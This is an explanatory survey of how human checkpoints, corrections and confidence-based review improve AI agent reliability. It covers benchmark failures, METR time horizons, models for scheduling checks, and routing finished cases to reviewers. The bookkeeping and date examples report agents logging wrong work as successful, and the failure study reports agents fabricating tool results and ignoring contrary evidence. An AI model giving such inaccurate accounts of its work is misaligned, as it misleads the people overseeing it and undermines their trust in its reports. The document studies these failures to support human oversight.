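# Human checkpoints and expert corrections for improving the reliability of AI agents

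## Why agents fail on long tasks, and what a human checkpoint does

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, choosing each step and using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Companies use agents to prepare insurance approvals, help sales staff with customer care and sort software incidents by urgency. Because later steps build on earlier ones, an early mistake can spoil the whole result. People can reduce that risk by checking the work at chosen points and correcting mistakes, but their time costs money and the task has to wait for them.

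A bookkeeping task shows how one error can spread to later steps. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. In one task, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a client company, Arcturus Digital, in an accounting program and then enter two invoices, a payment and a journal entry for it. At step 246, the agent opened the form for new customers. It typed in the contact person's name, Elena Vasquez, along with the company's name, and the program created a private individual instead of a company. The agent logged the step as a success, and all the later entries went to the wrong customer. About fifty steps later, the agent opened a balance report that showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" beside the expected $55,000, and it logged the accounting as finished.

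The benchmark awards points by automatically checking the final state. The customer record was worth 1 of the 33 points, and the invoices, payment and balance that depended on it were worth another 9. A bookkeeper who had looked at the record before the first invoice could have fixed it with a one-sentence instruction to delete the entry and register the company. After the invoices, the same fix means entering everything again. Nobody tested this checkpoint, and the correction alone would not have been enough to complete the task, since the agent also left out follow-up tasks in another program. Three other models registered the company correctly and still got amounts, dates or balances wrong.

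This run illustrates most of the vocabulary. The trajectory is the full record of its 398 steps, including everything the agent saw, did and produced. A checkpoint is a point where the agent waits for a person to inspect its work, and a pause after the customer form would have been one. Verification is the bookkeeper's judgment of whether the record is right. A correction is a short human input that changes what the agent does next, such as the instruction to register the company. If the bookkeeper had filled in the form herself, that would have been a takeover. Escalation means sending a case or an action to a person instead of letting the agent decide, which would have made sense here after the agent had struggled with one field of the form for twelve steps.

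The autonomous success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without human help, while system reliability is the share the agent and its overseers complete correctly together. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks correctly on its own, and reviewers notice 20 of the 40 failures and successfully correct 10 of them. The autonomous success rate is then 60% and system reliability is 70%, provided the reviewers don't turn any correct results into failures.

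### Compounding, and where the formula breaks

The higher failure rate of longer tasks is usually explained by multiplying the success probabilities of their steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n. That chance is about 35% for ten steps at 90% each, and about 54% for twelve steps at 95%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at step 69. Small improvements per step also compound, so going from 95% to 98% raises the twelve-step task's chance of success from 54% to 78%.

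If a person inspects the ten-step task at a checkpoint after step five and repairs every error, only the last five steps can spoil the result, and the success rate rises from 35% to 59%. Real reviewers miss some errors, so the gain depends on how many they catch as well as on where the checkpoint is placed.

Real steps are not independent, though, and the dependence between them can make a task either more or less likely to succeed. Agents repair some of their own errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and being better at adapting to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. But a repair can fail without the agent noticing. In another SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 logged that a bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March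 and opened the form to edit it. It never checked the date again, and its closing summary gave the date as 20 March even though the bill had not changed.

An error can also make the next one more likely. Wang and colleagues cite figures for the coding agent SWE-agent running on GPT-4, an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may account for part of that gap, because they produce both the first failure and the second. Sinha and colleagues, whose experiment the same paper cites, avoided this problem by planting wrong outputs in the history of a run. They measured lower accuracy afterwards.

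Errors cluster in hard cases, too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that the Berkeley research institute METR updates as it tests new models, includes results for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of tasks.

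When failures cluster in the same tasks, p^n underestimates how many tasks succeed for a given average step success rate. Suppose the steps in half of all tasks never fail, and the steps in the other half succeed 90% of the time. The average step success rate is 95%, for which p^n predicts that 54% of twelve-step tasks will succeed, but 64% do. Shi and colleagues call near-zero completion rates on their benchmark "a mathematical inevitability", but their own numbers fit the formula badly. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested, earned 43.9% of the available credit. At that rate, twelve independent checks would all pass in about one in 20,000 tasks. The model completed 3.8% of its tasks, or roughly four of 106. That is a very poor result for anyone hoping to hand over the work, but it is far higher than independence predicts. One wrong customer record can cause four checks to fail at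 once, and failures that share a cause ruin fewer tasks than the same number of scattered failures.

Wang and colleagues offer a better model, in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of being contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors are never repaired, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each contaminated step, about six in ten do. Wang and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from any agent. Still, the model shows that the purpose of a human checkpoint is to raise the chance of repair while the run can still be saved.

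### Where errors enter, and which controls reach them

In the main part of their November 2026 work, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that require web searches or code to answer. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole trajectory and filled in a 38-field form, recording the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, how that fault spread, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it, and which controls could have caught it.

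Faults in the Who&When runs usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of two thirds of the run. In 40 of the 95 runs, the agent made the wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25 it fabricated something, such as a lookup result that no tool had returned, and in 10 it misread or dropped an observation. In 71 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts, or a belief about what a web page contained.

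In 74 runs, the agents kept the faulty content and used it again. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, but in 60 of these the agents either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. An agent or a tool flagged some deviation in 29 runs. Agents retried or made new plans in 34 runs, but none of these attempts fully removed the faulty content. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so the same loop returned in another form. A human overseer's correction therefore has to address the false belief, which telling the agent to "try something else" probably will not do.

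The annotator also listed every control that could have observed and reached each fault, and named the most direct one. The main results were these:

| Control | Runs it could have reached, of 95 | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract that sets goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 64 | 17 |
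| Fresh check of the agent's beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stalls and stopping | 38 | 14 |
| A source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

Human review does poorly here, partly because of how it is classified. Wang and colleagues define it as inspecting a packet of effects and evidence, with the power to veto or escalate. Under their classification, a person who read the trajectory for neglected evidence would be doing the independent judge's work. Rewinding the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after rewinding.

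These counts call for some caution because the sample includes only failed runs. It therefore excludes any run in which an agent used the evidence, repaired its belief and succeeded, which partly explains the finding that no response fully worked. Wang and colleagues did not re-run any agent with a control in place, and no human annotator has yet checked the records for agreement. They did compare the origins with human labels of the decisive mistake in the 88 Who&When runs. In 52 of those runs, the origin fell within one step of the label, and where the two differed, the origin usually came earlier. The sample also contains no action that changed a shared or outside system, so it provides no evidence about errors that nobody can undo, such as a payment already sent.

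### How reliable agents are in 2026

METR measures progress by a time horizon. It times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the experts' time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way for 80% success. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum post *tdko's shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus cut the task length to less than a fifth. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about nine minutes.

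Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR has trouble measuring them. Since May 2026, it has warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which someone leaving an agent unsupervised might most want to know, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones. A horizon measures the difficulty of self-contained, automatically scored tasks by how long they take humans, not how long an agent can work alone.

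Independent reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is almost useless for predicting how hard a task is for an AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon and the nine-minute extrapolation both fall within that range, so they are less certain than they appear.

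Work outside the benchmark is even messier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work, that the 80% horizon for that work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. Agents are improving fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, which leaves human reviewers with the work that is hardest to judge.

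### How companies supervise agents

Most companies that deploy agents let them run only a few steps before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on step counts, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical necessity, then identifies risks. Teams said they limit the steps because of the complexity of the problems, unpredictable planning and delay.

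Pan and colleagues also asked how deployed systems are evaluated, and 74% of the 31 answers named human evaluation. They report that these systems depend "primarily" on it, but the survey can't show that, because respondents could choose several methods and 52% also named a language model as judge. The 74% also covers tests during development as well as checks on live work. The interviews show more clearly how live work is checked. People commonly act as final verifiers, as when an agent recommends a repair to a computer system and an engineer decides whether to carry it out.

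The sample over-represents the researchers' own professional networks, and the interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates, and agents have improved a good deal since the survey closed. The amount of work in a "step" also varies between systems. Ten steps may cover a whole insurance file in one system, while the bookkeeping agent needed twelve to get past a single field.

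## Where in a task to place the checks

How long an agent should work between checks depends on how often it makes mistakes, how long a check takes, and how much work a mistake spoils before someone finds it. Several recent models calculate a schedule from these quantities. Some space the checks equally and others don't, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how much a reviewer has to read each time.

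### Checks at equal intervals

The simplest model has a task of n steps, each of which fails with probability e regardless of what happened before. A person checks the work every k steps. A check takes as much time as c steps of work and never misses an error. When a check reveals an error, the agent discards everything since the previous check and redoes the whole segment. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the expected cost of the finished task, measured in steps:

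T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k)

A segment of k steps contains no error with probability (1 − e)^k. If each attempt succeeds with that probability, the agent needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Each attempt takes k steps of work plus c for the check, and the task has n/k segments. Multiplying the attempts per segment, the work per attempt and the number of segments gives the formula.

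Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent fails at 5% of them, and a check takes as long as three steps. Checking after every step gives T(1) = 84, because the person spends three times as long checking as the agent spends working. A single check at the end gives T(20) = 64, because the agent completes all 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time and so needs 2.8 attempts on average. Checking every five steps gives T(5) = 41, about half the time needed when checking every step.

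Setting the derivative of ln T(k) to zero gives k(k + c) = c/β, where β = −ln(1 − e) is close to e when errors are rare. The best interval is therefore k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), or 6.3 steps in this example. When errors are rare and checks are quick, k* approaches √(c/e), so a check that takes four times as long should come about half as often. The square root comes from an older rule by J. W. Young for how often a computer program should save its state.

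The exact interval matters little near the optimum: checking every four steps costs 43, the same as checking every ten. Overestimating the agent's reliability raises the cost more. If the agent fails at 10% of steps, checking every five steps costs 54, close to the best possible, while a single check at the end costs 189.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out chains of 16 calculations, each starting from the previous result, on numbers of up to 16 digits. It got 4.9% of the steps wrong. A program checked the segments, and the researchers counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. The intervals that required the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted from separate data. This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the program checked perfectly and the amount of work per check was assumed.

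Human checks don't fit this formula, which assumes that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. If checking time were instead proportional to the number of steps, it would be best to check every step, as Zhao and colleagues note. Reading ten steps together would save no time over reading them one by one, and an error could spoil more work before it was caught. Checking less often helps only because part of the time for each check is fixed, such as the time a reviewer needs to put down other work and remember what the task was about.

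The formula also assumes that every retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. But in METR's results for GPT-5, the agent failed many tasks in every run. A reviewer who only rejected such work would keep getting the same failure back. The agent needs a correction at that point, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Checks placed step by step

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that includes corrections, based on how people deal with an agent's mistakes. They watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants usually compared the final screen with the result they expected. If it looked wrong, they went through the history from the beginning until they found the faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid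 the work from there. Zhou and colleagues call this the Confirmation-Diagnosis-Correction-Redo pattern. It has four time costs:

- C_j is the time to confirm whether the work is right after step j.
- D_m is the time to inspect step m while looking for an error.
- F_m is the time to tell the agent how to fix step m.
- R_m is the time the agent takes to redo step m.

The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, that the user has to search for an error from the last verified step onwards, and that one wrong step makes every later step wrong. It also assumes that the user's verdict is always correct, but real reviewers make mistakes. Even the eight participants didn't always fit the model. Some hotel choices had no clear right answer, one experienced player of the cooking game Overcooked skipped straight to the part that looked wrong, and people sometimes preferred to fix a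 small mistake in the finished file themselves.

Let state i mean that the user has verified the first i steps, and let p_m be the probability that the agent gets step m right. T[i,j] is the expected time to finish the task from state i if the next check comes after step j, and V(i) is the smallest such time over all possible positions of that check. The model calculates T[i,j] as follows, with m running from i + 1 to j:

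T[i,j] = C_j + P(i,j) V(j) + Σ Q(i,m) [D_{i+1} + … + D_m + F_m + R_m + … + R_j + V(m − 1)]

P(i,j) is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, and Q(i,m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. The calculation always includes the user's effort to confirm the work. If the work is right, the task continues from state j. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects every step up to m and explains the fix, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The calculation then continues from state m − 1, the last state the user knows to be right.

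The last step always gets a check, so nothing remains to be done after it and V(n) = 0. A program can work backwards from there and compare every position for the next check, because it has already computed the values for later states. The only value not yet known is V(i) itself, which appears in its own formula because the agent returns to verified state i if the first step after it is wrong.

We can solve for V(i) algebraically. The probability of an error in that first step is 1 − p_{i+1} wherever the next check is, so V(i) has the same weight in every option. If A_j is the rest of T[i,j], then V(i) = min A_j + (1 − p_{i+1}) V(i), which gives V(i) = min A_j / p_{i+1}.

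Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time to explain fixes because the agent needs the same number of corrections under every schedule, about 1.3 on average in this example.

From state 4, only step 5 remains. The confirmation adds 1, and there is a 15% chance of having to inspect and redo the step, which adds 2. That makes 1.3, and dividing by 0.85 gives V(4) = 1.53. From state 3, the next check can come after step 4 or step 5. Waiting until step 5 adds 1 for the confirmation and, with probability 0.2775, 3 for inspection and redoing. There is also a 0.1275 chance that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong, which leads back to state 4 and adds 1.53. The sum is 2.03, and dividing by 0.85 gives 2.39. Checking after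 step 4 gives 2.96, so it is better to wait.

Continuing to the start gives the following expected times, with the best choice in each row in bold:

| Last verified step | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
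| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best schedule therefore has checks after steps 2 and 5. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3. In the policy that Zhou and colleagues print for this example, the next check is at step 2 from starting point 1, step 3 from starting point 2, and step 5 from starting point 3. This agrees with the table if a starting point means the next step to run.

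The expected time is 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. These figures exclude the first run of each step, which adds five units in every case. The early check saves time because the first two steps are the least reliable and an error in either would spoil the other three.

Unlike the fixed-interval formula, this model assumes that the correct steps before an error are kept, so finding the error late wastes less work. But it also assumes that a corrected step is as likely to fail as it was the first time. If the user's explanation usually solves the problem, errors waste less work than the model predicts.

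In simulations, the best schedule had fewer checks when the agent was more reliable. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues assumed that a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting each step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. With a success rate of 70% per step or lower, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, a single check at the end was best. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable, the checks clustered around those steps.

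They also compared their schedules with randomly placed checks, running 5,000 simulated tasks for each policy. The optimised schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy, which used the same number of checks on average. So when all steps are about equally reliable, most of the gain comes from choosing a sensible number of checks. Exactly where they are placed matters more when some steps are known to be unreliable.

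### What the user study measured

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers scripted the errors, basing them on failures they had seen in real agents, and fixed the time each step took. Every participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with only a check at the end. The content differed between the two versions, but the error was in the same place. Each participant also did one task without an error, so they would not always expect one.

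With intermediate checks, participants finished in 228.9 seconds on average, compared with 264.7 seconds with only a final check, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because participants had spent time on earlier checks and found nothing.

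These differences matter because the first fault usually came early in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. If that pattern holds for other agents, early checks are more useful than the user study's average suggests.

However, every pair of tasks in the main comparison contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step, about a third of the shopping and image-editing tasks would contain no errors, and an intermediate check on those tasks only adds time. Real tasks can also contain several errors, which would make intermediate checks more useful. The 13.54% saving therefore applies to tasks with a scripted error, and the average saving in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

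The study measured completion time and did not test whether intermediate checks lead to more correct results. It also did not compare the model's schedule with any other intermediate schedule, so the evidence that the model places checks well comes from the simulations. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end.

Much of the saved time was waiting time. Across both conditions, participants spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent, 13% confirming and 9% looking for errors. Intermediate checks reduced the time spent redoing work by 22% and the time spent looking for errors by 17%, but increased the time spent confirming. An employee who would otherwise sit and watch the agent benefits from all the time saved, but one who does other work while waiting benefits much less and is interrupted more often. For the second employee, the model's confirmation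 time should include the time lost to each interruption, which would lower the recommended number of checks.

### Whether the gaps should grow

In the fixed-interval model, equal gaps are best because a segment's cost depends only on its length and rises increasingly fast with length, so lengthening one of two equal segments adds more cost than shortening the other by the same amount saves. In the 20-step example, two segments of ten steps cost 43 in total, while segments of five and fifteen cost 49.

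Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a different conclusion for work such as writing a paper or building a website. In their model, an agent produces a document in T stages, and a person reviews it K times. The person knows what the finished document should be like, but the agent has only a short description. At each review, the person comments on everything written so far, and the agent revises it before continuing. The aim is to minimise the document's errors, measured as the squared distance between what the agent wrote and what the person wanted, plus a penalty for the reviews.

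The model makes five assumptions:

- What the person wants from later stages doesn't depend on what the agent has drafted in the meantime.
- The expected error of a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- This error grows with every stage that passes without a review.
- A review reduces the error of the stages written since the previous one to a fixed fraction of what it was.
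- A review costs more the later it comes, because the person has more to read.

From these assumptions, Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on. The result also covers the gap before the first review, but not the stretch after the last one.

Suppose an agent works for ten stages, with gaps of five, three and one before the three reviews. The reviews come after stages 5, 8 and 9, and the person reads 22 stages in total (5 + 8 + 9). If the gaps are reversed, the reviews come after stages 1, 4 and 9, and the person reads only 14. The expected error is the same because it depends on the lengths of the gaps, not their order. Whenever a longer gap comes before a shorter one, swapping them moves the review between them earlier and leaves the others in place. The swap always reduces the reading without changing the expected error, so a schedule with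 shrinking gaps can't be the best one.

Luo and Ding also give a formula for the gaps when uncertainty grows steadily and reading time is proportional to length. Ignoring rounding, each gap should exceed the previous one by λ/(κσ²), where λ is the burden of reading one stage, σ² is the uncertainty that each stage adds, and κ is the fraction of the error that remains after a review. With κ = 0.2 and λ/σ² = 0.4, each gap is two stages longer than the one before, and three reviews of a ten-stage task come after stages 1, 4 and 9. If the burden of reading is high enough, all the reviews should come right at the start, with the rest of the work left unreviewed.

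In both models, errors accumulate between checks. The models give different answers because the fixed-interval model assumes every check takes the same effort, while Luo and Ding's reviews take more effort as the document grows. Luo and Ding show that when reviewing takes negligible effort, the gaps before reviews should differ by at most one stage. Zhou and colleagues got growing gaps from their own model when they made later confirmations slower in a simulation.

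The best spacing depends on whether a reviewer has to reread old work. In Luo and Ding's model, the person rereads the whole document at each review, even though rereading stages that have already passed doesn't improve them further. If the person read only what was new, the effort of each review would depend on the length of the gap before it, and there would be no reason to let the gaps grow. This is closer to what happened in Zhou and colleagues' study, where the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks because participants only had to consider the latest steps. For an agent that works through a list of separate actions, roughly equal gaps with extra checks at fragile steps make more sense. Growing gaps suit a document whose parts have to fit together, because a reviewer has to look at the old sections to judge a new one.

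Equal gaps also help when the checks are meant to find which step caused a failure. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) models the evidence of a step's effect as fading with each later step. In a simulated 20-step task, checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41 in tracing the cause. Grouping the three checks near the start or near the end raised it to 0.77, because either arrangement leaves one long stretch without a check, in which the evidence fades. The comparison covers only this error, not the time that reading takes.

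Luo and Ding tested their principle on two kinds of work, with language models playing all the roles. In one test, a small DeepSeek model wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine-learning papers in ten stages, knowing only each paper's title and abstract. A larger DeepSeek model had the real section in front of it and acted as the human reviewer. In the other test, the small model built ten web pages, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed them against a design brief that the builder couldn't see. The model that played the reviewer also graded the finished work from 1 to 10. Each schedule had three reviews, apart from one with none:

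| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Related work: score | Related work: tokens read | Web pages: score | Web pages: stages read |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

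Reviews clearly helped in both tests, but the evidence about their timing is weak. For the related-work sections, the five schedules with reviews differed by at most 0.20 points, with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.18. Three late reviews scored practically the same as the best schedule. Their only disadvantage was greater reviewing effort, which follows from measuring effort by the length of the draft. Differences were larger for the web pages, but they didn't consistently favour growing gaps. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 did best, while gaps of 1, 3 and 5 scored lower than the nearly equal gaps of 2, 3 and 3. Three reviews in a row at the start scored lowest of all the schedules with reviews.

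The schedules Luo and Ding chose also made the test easy to pass. Four of the five, including the one they call uniform, had gaps that never shrank, so only the schedule with three late reviews could have contradicted the principle. Luo and Ding still count it as support that the schedules with the best balance of quality and cost were among those four. A better test would compare reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 with reviews after stages 5, 8 and 9, which have the same gaps in reverse order. It would also need human reviewers, whose reading time might not rise in proportion to the length of the draft. Until then, the principle is a sound result about a model whose assumptions fit some kinds of work better than others.

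### Reviewing the plan before the work starts

The earliest possible checkpoint comes before the agent acts, when it writes a plan and a person corrects or approves it. Zhou and colleagues propose this because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. Some systems already let users see and change the plan, such as Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents.

Suppose reviewing a plan takes as long as three steps of work, and a faulty plan would otherwise go unnoticed for 20 steps that the agent then has to repeat. By this rough calculation, the review saves time on average if more than 15% of plans are faulty, or more than 30% if the reviewer notices only half of the faults. The threshold is lower for longer tasks, since reading a plan usually takes much less time than doing the work that follows from it.

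The evidence for reviewing plans is indirect. Zhou and colleagues did not test their proposal, and the 29% saving on early errors came from checking steps the agent had already taken. Most of the failures Wang and colleagues examined began with a misunderstanding of the task, but the misunderstanding was not always in the plan, and nobody repeated those runs with a corrected plan.

Luo and Ding's results give some support to early feedback in general. When reviews came only after the first three of ten stages, related-work sections improved about 80% as much as they did under the best schedule, and web pages about 55% as much. A reviewer who knows what the finished work should look like can evidently pass on much of that knowledge early. However, the simulated reviewers commented on actual paragraphs and pages. A misunderstanding may be harder to notice in a plan, where a vague sentence can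 fit both what the user wants and what the agent is about to do.

Some errors appear only when the agent carries out the plan. The most frequent error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between what an agent said it was doing and what it did. One agent reported choosing 4 July as the start date of a trip, while the screen showed 9 July. The bookkeeping agent's wrong customer record was a similar mistake, and a reviewer would have had no reason to reject a plan to register the client and then enter its invoices. But a plan can show which steps many later ones depend on, and the next check belongs right after those steps.

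## Which finished cases to send to a human reviewer

Checks during the work suit long tasks with steps that easily go wrong. Many agents instead work through a series of separate cases, such as insurance files, and people see only the finished results. Reading every result would use up much of the time the agent saves, so a company has to decide which ones to accept unread.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which finished cases to send to a human reviewer and applies it to 16 agent systems. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The paper comes mainly from Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. The method starts from a reliability target, such as 76% of cases correct, finds the cheapest review rule that should meet it, and then tests that rule on new cases.

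### The threshold rule

When the agent finishes a case, it states its confidence s that the result is right, as a percentage. The company accepts the result if s is at or above a threshold τ, and sends the case to a reviewer if s is lower. System reliability is then

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases the company accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The review rate is 1 − c. Raising the threshold lowers c, and it also raises a if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

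The expected cost per case is

C = k_m + k_h(1 − c)

where k_m is the cost of running the agent on one case and k_h is the cost of one review. The company pays k_m for every case, because the agent has already done the work by the time the threshold applies. For a given agent, the cheapest threshold is therefore the one with the lowest review rate among those that meet the target. The review rate alone can't settle the choice between two agents, since the one that needs fewer reviews may cost more to run.

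The threshold also does not affect what the agent does, so Chatrath and colleagues could run each agent once and try every threshold on the saved results. This would not work for checks in the middle of a task, because a correction there changes what the agent does afterward.

### How well confidence picks out errors

A risk-coverage curve shows how much a confidence threshold can reduce errors among accepted cases. Finished cases are accepted in order of the agent's confidence, highest first, and the curve plots risk (the share of accepted cases that are wrong) against coverage (the share of all cases accepted). On the cases used to set the thresholds, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had error rates of 27.5% and 27.2% when every case was accepted. When only the most confident half was accepted, the rates were 16.3% and 20.8%. If confidence were unrelated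 to correctness, both would have stayed at about 27%.

The area under this curve depends heavily on how often the agent is right, so Chatrath and colleagues use AUROC to measure the ranking alone. AUROC is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen case it got right than about a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success ranks above every failure. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601, while the 16 systems ranged from 0.563 to 0.711.

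An agent is well calibrated if the results it gives 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but its confidence may still fail to rank right results above wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of two agents that review code. One always states 70% confidence, and the other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If the first agent is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because any threshold either accepts all its results or rejects them all. For the second agent, any threshold between 30% and 95% separates the successes from the failures. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower is better. If both agents are right 70% of the time, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.03.

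Agents' stated confidence is usually too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this for all three prompting methods it compared, and concludes that the numbers can rank cases but need correcting before being read as probabilities. The agents in the READY study had an average confidence of 89% when they answered "No" to an audit question, but only 66% of those answers were right. A manager who set the threshold at 90% and expected at most one error in ten would probably get more, so the threshold has to be based on cases with known answers.

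Accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent ranks its own errors. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12. Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC but one of the lowest accuracies (66.4%). One reason an accurate agent can still rank its errors poorly is that it may misunderstand a rule and apply it with the same confidence every time, so its confidence doesn't help identify those errors.

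Xue, Chatrath and Zhu conclude in *Introducing READY* that accuracy and knowing when to escalate are different skills. That may well be true, but 16 systems are too few to show that the two are unrelated. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with any correlation between about −0.6 and 0.4. Each AUROC also has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which would make any real relationship look weaker. A company still can't infer an agent's routing quality from its benchmark score, so it has to measure routing quality separately.

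### The clinical-audit study

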